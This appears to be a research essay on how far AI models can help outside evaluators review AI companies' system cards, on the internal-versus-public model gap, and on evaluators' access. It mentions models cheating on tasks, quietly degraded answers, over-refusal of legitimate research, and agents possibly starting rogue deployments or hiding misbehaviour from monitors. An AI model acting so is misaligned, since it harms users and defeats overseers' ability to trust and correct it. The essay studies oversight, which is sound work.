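The agents did best when told what to test for, and worst when they had to work out for themselves what was wrong, though the jobs differ in more than difficulty, so we shouldn't compare the percentages too closely. A reviewer who already suspects that a model flatters its users could reasonably ask an agent to write the test. An agent can also help a reviewer who wants to know whether anything is wrong by finding problems, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

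These agents ran on 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better. But results on real faults may be worse, because the researchers knew there was something to find, and a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that direct questions don't reveal. An investigating agent's success varied greatly with how the behaviour was trained in. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. A detection rate from one set of altered models is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would find in a new commercial model.

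Evaluation awareness limits automated probing too, however many scenarios the auditor model produces.

### Checking the claims in a document

The closest published measurements of how well AI can review system cards and risk reports come from tests on scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested whether several models could find 91 errors in 83 published papers, each error serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21% and a precision of 6%.

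The precision figure may be too low. If a model found a real mistake that nobody had noticed before, the finding would count as a false alarm because it would not match any of the 91 known errors. The recall figure doesn't have this problem.

A narrower assignment and a newer model produced far fewer false alarms. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables, and to ignore matters of opinion such as a paper's importance. Experts examined 316 of its objections and agreed with 263, a precision of 83%. They judged each objection on its merits, so the checker got credit for finding errors that nobody had noticed before.

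A checker with high precision can still miss most errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao, Payan and colleagues inserted mistakes that undermined papers' main claims, making 713 pairs of papers and errors. Even with ten guesses per paper, GPT-5, the best model they tested, identified the inserted mistake only 39% of the time.

Suppose a system card makes 400 checkable claims, 20 of them flawed, and a person needs an hour to check each one. An AI checker with 70% recall that wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims would find 14 of the flaws and raise 38 false alarms. The reviewer would then spend 52 hours checking the 52 flagged claims, instead of 400 hours checking them all, but would miss six flaws.

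Only 27% of the checker's flags are right, but without it, a reviewer who had 52 hours and picked claims at random would find between two and three flaws on average.

| Method | Hours of human work | Flaws found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | 400 | 20 |
| Check 52 claims at random | 52 | 2.6 on average |
| Check what one AI checker flags | 52 | 14 |
| Check what either of two AI checkers flags | About 90 | About 18 |

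(The table assumes that the person never misjudges a claim. The last row also assumes that the two checkers make their mistakes independently.)

The last row is optimistic because two models trained in similar ways are likely to miss some of the same things, and two copies of one model are even more likely to. However, Son and colleagues found that a model rarely reported the same errors when they ran it again on the same paper. Repeated runs may therefore find more errors, but the inconsistency is also a reason to trust any single run less.

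The checker in the example also performs better than some measurements suggest. With GPT-5's 39% recall in *FLAWS*, it would find about eight of the 20 flaws. An experienced reviewer would also start with the claims that matter most and look weakest, rather than picking claims at random. The fair comparison is therefore between the checker and that reviewer's judgement, which is harder to measure.

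The count of missed flaws also doesn't measure how serious they are. Missing six typing errors in an appendix matters little, but the review has failed if one of the six flaws is the reason the company thinks its model can't help make a weapon. A checker is most useful when it can rank its objections by seriousness as well as produce them.

A biology exercise in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that models still rank ideas and evidence poorly. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis. But the model overestimated how new its ideas were, cited work that was only loosely relevant, and misjudged which technical details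 mattered.

The same exercise shows that work done faster with a model can still be poor. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. If the teams needed about 16 hours, as the card's wording suggests, the model made them roughly seven times faster by that estimate. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

This suggests that a reviewer could let a model gather the literature on a disputed premise, redo the arithmetic and compare a card with earlier ones. The reviewer would still have to separate the significant objections from the minor ones, as METR does in its reviews.

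### Re-running experiments

A reviewer who doubts a result can try to reproduce it, and AI has become good at this when the original code and data are available. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from 90 scientific papers. An agent receives a paper's code and data, and must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of the tasks at the hardest level.

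By December 2025 Kapoor considered the benchmark solved. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% in the researchers' own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the researchers checked the marking by hand and accepted correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected. A reviewer given Opus 4.5 in the weaker scaffold would have concluded that it failed at this work more than half the time.

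Rebuilding an experiment from a written description is much harder. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. Models have improved greatly since then, but a system card usually describes its experiments in less detail than a research paper. Access to a company's code could therefore help a reviewer more than a somewhat better model.

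Pass-or-fail scoring may hide gradual progress on this kind of work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, tested 12 models released over three years on a single research-reproduction task. Scoring partial progress showed that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been growing steadily. The post also cites METR's finding that many AI-written code changes pass the automated tests of SWE-bench, a software benchmark, but are not good enough for a project to accept. Similarly, a reproduction's code can run and give a plausible number without doing quite what the original experiment did.

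More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used records of work by the company's own staff to estimate how often agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by job. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the same pattern held for evaluators, an agent could watch a long experiment overnight and report when something broke, but a person would often have to help set it up. Outsiders might have lower success rates, since they know less about the company's systems.

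*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's commentary on forecasts of AI progress, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out the messier parts of a job. This matters to a reviewer deciding how far to trust an agent, because a benchmark score only shows what a model can do after someone has turned the work into a well-defined task.

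AI agents show the same weakness when they do open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can run experiments successfully and still not produce research that an expert in the subject will accept.

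### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

Evaluators also have to decide what to test. In METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models on work relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks called for judgement. In one, which was very close to METR's own job, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them.

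Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

These findings are compatible if a design can meet METR's standard without being one its researchers would want to use. On that reading, the models have improved but don't yet save an evaluator much work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, so we may not find out promptly when that changes.

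The auditing agent whose tests worked 88% of the time appears to have had an easier task. It started with a description of the behaviour it was meant to detect, and its test succeeded if it could tell two models apart. METR's task left more of the design to the model, and success required experienced evaluators to find the outcome worth having. This suggests that deciding what is worth measuring is harder than building a test for a known behaviour.

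Another of METR's tasks bears on how well AI could review a company's argument. Models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did less well than people. METR had used similar material before, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of its release (METR 2026). One of the five tasks in that evaluation, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of arguments that people have rated. METR had 10 business days of access to the model for all five tasks.

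A risk report also relies on a chain of reasoning, and the reviewer has to notice where it is weak. METR made this kind of judgement when it objected that a model can be easy to trick and still be good at complicated work. But philosophical arguments are only a rough stand-in for safety arguments, which depend much more on technical facts. Human raters also disagree with each other about arguments, so part of the gap might reflect a difference in taste.

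Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind *CORE-Bench*, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also argues, from early evidence on a new test called InnovationEval, that AI can't yet automate AI research as a whole.

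### Checkable work and judgement

A common explanation for this uneven performance is that developers can train models more easily on tasks that a computer can grade. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. It is harder to apply to choosing a research question, since the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good.

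Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has said that agents are best at software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested explanations of this kind. GPT-5.4 was put inside the environments of METR's tasks and rated each task on various properties, and the ratings were compared with how difficult AI agents had found the tasks. Simple, measurable properties explained the differences in difficulty poorly. However, METR's software tasks can all be scored, so they may not vary enough in how easy they are to check to show the full effect of that property.

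Reviewers can safely rely on a model where its output is easy to check, even if checkability is a poor guide to where models do well. If a model flags a passage in a transcript or a disagreement between two tables in a card, the reviewer can find out in a few minutes whether it is right, so a false alarm wastes little time. But if the model finds nothing suspicious in 10,000 transcripts, the only complete check is to read them all. Planting known examples of problems among the transcripts helps, but this measures recall only for problems the reviewer has already imagined.

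The largest gains should therefore come from using AI to search transcripts, check calculations, compare versions of a document, re-run experiments whose code is available, and write tests for specific behaviours. Test writing is on this list because the reviewer can try the test on a model known to have the behaviour. AI can also help with literature searches if a person opens the sources.

AI helps much less with choosing what to test, deciding how much a flaw matters, judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and noticing what a company has left out. METR noticed that Anthropic's section on automated research addressed only full automation. A checker going claim by claim could have caught every false statement in that section and still missed the omission.

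## How much more would the best internal model help than a public one?

Reviewers can already pay for a strong public model and use it to search transcripts or compare tables. The case for lending them an internal model depends on how much more they could do with it. Nardo, whose post introduced the term "model access gap", suggests a rough threshold below which the gap is negligible. Outsiders have "parity" if they would rather work 1.2 times as fast with their present models than switch to the ones insiders use. For a team of ten, a 1.2x gap is equivalent to about two extra colleagues.

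### Where the gap comes from

*Model access for third-parties* ranks models that companies never release as the most serious source of the gap, followed by release delays, safeguards, cost and usage limits, and tuning.

At the end of June 2026, the public couldn't buy the most powerful models. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. Safety researchers mostly had to use Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic announced alongside Mythos 5. Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that this would be the last generation almost anyone could buy. That hasn't happened so far, as companies have since sold newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. They can still hold back particular models, though.

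Delays to public release are more common. In *An Americanized Caste System*, eablair1 quotes a memo obtained by Axios in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman hoped to release the model broadly within a couple of weeks. Nardo expects delays to grow, mainly because governments will play a larger part in release decisions, and guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months.

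Companies also have a strong reason to keep delays short. The policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026) points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them money.

Anthropic's recent models fit Nardo's range. The Indian Express reports that one of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in July 2026. It was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, about three to four months later. Staff may not have had a usable version for all of that time.

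Nardo didn't expect safeguards to matter much and hadn't seen safety researchers complain about refusals, but several people then complained in the comments. One said cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on AI control (getting useful work safely out of models that might be untrustworthy), and that Fable's safeguards affected a broader range of work. Another said Fable blocked anything involving pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), even for toy models.

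A strategy researcher at Forethought, a research organisation, said Fable had blocked them "reasonably often" over about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Of the complaints, this was the closest to a reviewer's work. Someone else asked Fable about a claim that the human brain is undertrained and was immediately switched to an older model, possibly because of the biology filter. When another user tried to reproduce the problem, the safeguard triggered as the model wrote about spiking neural networks, which imitate brain cells, but the same topic didn't trigger it in Claude Code.

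One user, however, used Fable for about two million tokens of work on the inner workings of small models without being blocked. That user worded requests neutrally and started new conversations, whereas someone who reported refusals had switched to Fable in the middle of a long conversation with another model. These are anecdotes from one comment thread, so we can't tell how often a typical reviewer would be refused. Reviewers can at least see when they have been refused. One researcher stopped using Fable for this kind of work out of fear that it would quietly give worse answers, a reasonable worry because Anthropic had disclosed doing this for some requests about developing frontier models.

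Cost limits how much work outsiders can give a model. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but a large difference would matter much more to someone who wanted a model to read thousands of long transcripts several times than to someone reviewing one 300-page card. Nardo thinks philanthropists could cover the costs if companies charged outsiders no markup.

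In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater gave an example of the value of tuning. It tested frontier models on document-analysis tasks that its investors considered trivial, and the models scored around 50%. Prompts written by its experts raised the scores, but they stayed below 80%. Bridgewater then trained a freely downloadable Chinese model on examples its experts had labelled, and that model scored 84.7% at about a fourteenth of the running cost.

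Nardo doesn't expect tuning to add much to the gap, because a company tunes its internal models for its own work and most of the benefit should carry over to similar work outside. Bridgewater's result suggests that tuning can matter for specialised reading. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes get a better tool without anyone's permission if they have enough expert-labelled examples. Reviewers of system cards have few such examples, because only a handful of detailed reviews exist.

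Insiders also have information that no model would give outsiders. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* looks at the extra information employees of AI companies have about safety research, model capabilities and algorithms, separately from their use of newer models.

### What a fixed delay costs

Nardo illustrates the disadvantage of delay with figures from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures show how much uplift AI would provide in software research and development at three future dates. The last column below divides the insiders' uplift by the uplift of someone using an AI model three or six months older.

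| Forecast date | Newest internal model | Model 3 months old | Model 6 months old | Insiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.5x | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20 to 189 times |

(Nardo put question marks beside the 2x and the 1.5x.)

In the forecast, AI can automate coding by June 2028, outperforms top human experts by February 2029 and is superintelligent by May 2029. The delay is the same in every row, but the lead grows much larger.

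The insiders' lead grows because the forecast has progress speeding up, so an outsider three months behind is always missing the latest and largest jump in uplift. In the AI Futures figures, uplift rises nearly threefold in the three months to November 2028, about ninefold in the next three, and twentyfold in the three after that. If uplift instead doubled every year at a steady rate, a three-month-old model would always give about 84% of the newest model's uplift, and the insiders' lead would stay at 1.19 times, just inside Nardo's threshold.

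All of this depends on forecasts of events more than a year away, and the recent evidence about them is mixed. thezvi describes METR's November findings as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same forecasters. But Naam argues that, in OpenAI's records of real work, the length of task that its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than that scenario predicts. If only the dates are wrong, the large gaps between internal and public models will come earlier or later than forecast, but if progress accelerates less sharply, they may not come at all.

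A model that is a few months behind is noticeably less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best freely downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But index points don't translate directly into hours saved for evaluators.

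Nardo also warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because AI helps less with most of the work outsiders will do than with software research. How much it overstates the gap depends on how much of the outsiders' work AI can speed up.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Let p be the share of a reviewer's original working time that goes on tasks AI can speed up, and s the factor by which it speeds them up. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

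1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The first term in the denominator is the time the reviewer still spends on everything else, and the second is the time the faster tasks now take.

The May 2026 review by METR (2026) gives a rough estimate of p. Listing disagreements and then writing a draft took 39 of the 63 days (about 60%) between receiving the additional material and publishing. This is a generous estimate, since AI couldn't have sped up all the work in those 39 days, and METR probably spent some of them waiting for replies.

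If AI can speed up 60% of the work (p = 0.6), a model that works ten times as fast as the reviewer makes the whole review 2.17 times as fast. Replacing it with one that works twenty times as fast raises that to 2.33, a gain of 7%. With p = 0.95, the same replacement raises the overall speed from 6.9 to 10.3 times, a gain of 49%. Nardo's 1.2x threshold is well above the first gain and well below the second. The gain would reach 1.2x if AI could speed up about 83% of the work.

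The same formula can turn the AI Futures figures into gaps for a whole review:

| Forecast date and age of the public model | Gap if p = 0.6 | Gap if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028, 3 months | 1.14x | 1.35x |
| June 2028, 6 months | 1.30x | 1.76x |
| February 2029, 3 months | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| February 2029, 6 months | 1.43x | 5.5x |
| May 2029, 3 months | 1.02x | 1.21x |
| May 2029, 6 months | 1.17x | 3.1x |

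If AI can help with only 60% of the work, a three-month delay always slows a reviewer by less than 1.2x, even when the internal model is twenty times as fast at its share of the work. By May 2029 the gaps in the table are shrinking, because both models finish their share so quickly that the reviewer's own work takes nearly all the remaining time. However fast the AI becomes, the reviewer can work at most 2.5 times as fast with p = 0.6, or 20 times as fast with p = 0.95.

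At least for reviewing, this makes it hard to accept Nardo's suggestion that parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff. A gain that large is possible only if AI can speed up more than 90% of the work.

But a better model may also raise p. If an internal model could reliably do work that the public one couldn't, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 while s stayed at 10, the whole review would go about 24% faster, which is a bigger gain than doubling the model's speed would give. Speed also doesn't measure quality. If the internal model found 18 of a card's 20 flaws and the public one found 14, the internal model would be worth having even if the review took just as long.

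The formula also treats a review as a fixed amount of work, but a reviewer with a faster reading tool might read many more transcripts. METR researcher Kwa (2026) mainly uses a different formula that allows for this, in a note on Anthropic's productivity that gives his own opinion and not METR's. In his formula, multiplying the output of one part of the job by s multiplies the value of the whole job by s to the power p. With p = 0.6, going from ten to twenty times the output raises that value by 52%, compared with 7% under the fixed-work formula.

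Anthropic's own figures favour Kwa's formula, at least for research. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and more code were useless without proportionally more of everything else, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code worth writing.

The right formula depends on the reviewer's task. When a reviewer is searching for rare misbehaviour, reading ten times as many transcripts is useful in itself. When a reviewer has to decide whether a company's argument leaves something out, more reading soon stops helping, so the stricter formula probably fits better.

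### How much faster Anthropic's staff have become

Anthropic's employees have used its models before anyone else, so their work should show how much early access helps. Kwa assumes that coding took half their time before AI. Eight times as much code then implies that each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done, the square root of eight. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under most plausible assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work.

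The quality of the code matters more. AI-written code may use more lines for the same job. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With AI, people also write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams every dependency between a project's tasks. After considering such problems, Kwa settles on roughly 2.5x.

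His figures can also be used to estimate the effect of a one-quarter delay. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots gives researcher uplifts of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. By this measure, someone using the previous quarter's tools would have been behind by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview, and by 1.17 in the following quarter. The first factor is above Nardo's threshold and the second is just below it. Some of the increase must have come from staff learning to use the tools, which would make these estimates too high. They also leave out any help AI gave with work other than coding, which would make them too low.

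METR's November investigation looked at Anthropic as a whole. Scores on the company's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These findings are good evidence that the internal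 models are stronger than the public ones, but the index mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, so the findings don't show how much better the internal models would be at reviewing a safety argument.

Staff estimates of their own speed are much higher. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Mythos 5. This roughly twofold difference comes from something close to a direct comparison between a newer internal model and an older one.

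METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so they may finish writing an experiment sooner and then wait just as long for it to run. Under a formula that Ryan Greenblatt suggested and Kwa uses, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for the company's overall progress to double. If they were 12 times as productive, progress would be nearly four times as fast, which is more than the 3x that METR said wouldn't surprise it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

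Even if we believe the polls, they don't imply a large gap for every reviewer. Suppose the internal model makes the suitable tasks go 12 times as fast and the older one makes them go 6 times as fast. By the stricter formula, the whole review would go 1.11 times as fast with the internal model as with the older one if p = 0.6, and 1.61 times as fast if p = 0.95.

### Self-reports and controlled trials

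A 2025 controlled trial gave good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

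The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. In terms of uplift, they believed they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, when the true figure was about 0.84. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. METR began a new experiment, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as Kwa explains. If the people who benefit most are the least willing to risk having to work without it, they will stay out of the trial and the measured benefit will be too small. In a February 2026 update, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR said that developers were probably getting more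 of a speed-up than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Controlled trials now probably underestimate uplift, while self-reports have overestimated it in the past. The median employee in Anthropic's surveys reported a 4x gain in output in March 2026 and about 12x seven months later. In response to the March figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party should survey and interview the staff instead.

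If employees exaggerate by the same proportion every time, the 2x gap between the two most recent models could still be right, because the exaggeration cancels out in the ratio. But they may exaggerate more for a new model than for one they are used to. None of these studies measured reviewers. The developers in the 2025 trial were experts working on familiar material, as an experienced reviewer of system cards would be. The trial is therefore a reason not to assume that a stronger model will save such a reviewer much time.

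### What a better scaffold can change

A better scaffold can make as much difference as a better model. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the material available to the model as it works through a long task.

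The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. The higher score should matter more to a reviewer, because it shows what the model can do with good supporting software. Game scores are a poor proxy for how well a model can review a safety argument, but a model reading a 300-page card and its supporting files also has to keep track of a lot of material. Claude Opus 4.5's score on *CORE-Bench* likewise nearly doubled when the model ran in Claude Code.

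An evaluator who borrowed an internal model but ran it in a basic scaffold might therefore get less from it than from a public model in a good one. Companies may also be able to close some of the access gap without lending out unreleased models by sharing their scaffolds, or evaluators may be able to do so by building better ones. We can't tell how much from the polls at Anthropic, because they didn't separate the effect of newer models from that of the software around them.

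Evaluators could measure the difference with a fairly small test. They could plant known flaws in several old system cards and give reviewers either a public or an internal model, running each model in either a basic scaffold or the company's own. Counting the flaws found and the hours spent would show whether the model or the scaffold made more difference, and whether the gain from an internal model exceeds 1.2x.

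## What access do outside evaluators have now?

To run that test, evaluators would need permission to use an internal model as a tool, and it isn't clear that any of them has it. During 2026, AI companies gave outside teams much deeper access to their models, records and staff than before, but they did so to let the teams examine the models. Six METR employees inside Anthropic are the most likely to have that permission, since their access resembles that of the company's own risk assessors.

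### Testing models from outside

In a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have protected it well against strong security and monitoring.

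METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. Some earlier agreements had required such approval, so METR had more independence this time. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

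The terms still protected the companies a good deal. A company could leave the pilot without any public explanation until it had approved what METR could disclose. If a company had disliked its private report and left, readers of the public version wouldn't have known that it ever took part. METR announced redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment.

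METR tested a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. An API lets evaluators send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, and it received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. In its summary, METR doesn't say how long the test lasted.

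The extra information mattered because METR didn't consider any of its estimates from the main test reliable. It put the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it threw out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Although METR had a version of the model without safeguards, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared from its own testing to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

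OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the test. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says their review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

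Other outside testers have had similar access. Apollo Research says in *Scheming research* that it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and tested Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards because they are meant to measure what a model can do when safeguards don't limit it.

Government institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave the US and UK institutes early versions of its o3 model. The US institute tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, and the UK institute's tests included cyber and chemical abilities. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, says that from May 2025 the UK institute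 also attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with "access to non-public tools". Both accounts originate with OpenAI and are more than a year old.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained why testing through an API was no longer enough. It had found some open misbehaviour, which it considered partly reassuring because a company that notices and reports small problems would probably notice larger ones. If later models misbehaved less, they might have improved or might have learned to hide their misbehaviour from the company's monitors, and an evaluator can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

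### Working inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, using its equipment and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators with access like an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". That month evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions included control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

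Both companies had already tried something similar on a small scale, when they let METR staff test their internal monitoring for three weeks. At OpenAI, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research did the testing from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

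In October Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact confidential details and the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's.

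METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture. Reuters gives no end date for the arrangement. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents, and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

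Being inside the company should let METR find things that Anthropic's staff didn't think to send. For its May 2026 review, METR had worked mainly from what the company supplied. This included an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the staff survey's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator with access like an employee's can look for other documents and ask why they weren't supplied.

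SecureBio has much less access. It is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The terms of that tier could conflict with SecureBio's own rules. SecureBio says it discloses in its public reports which versions of a model it could test, and whether it had too little access to assess something important. In the first tier, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish such a complaint about Anthropic. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

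Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Shortly before Anthropic announced the tiers, Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October, weeks after their public promises, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

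The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. The second would be a serious drawback in a field with so few experienced evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the story didn't describe all of its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

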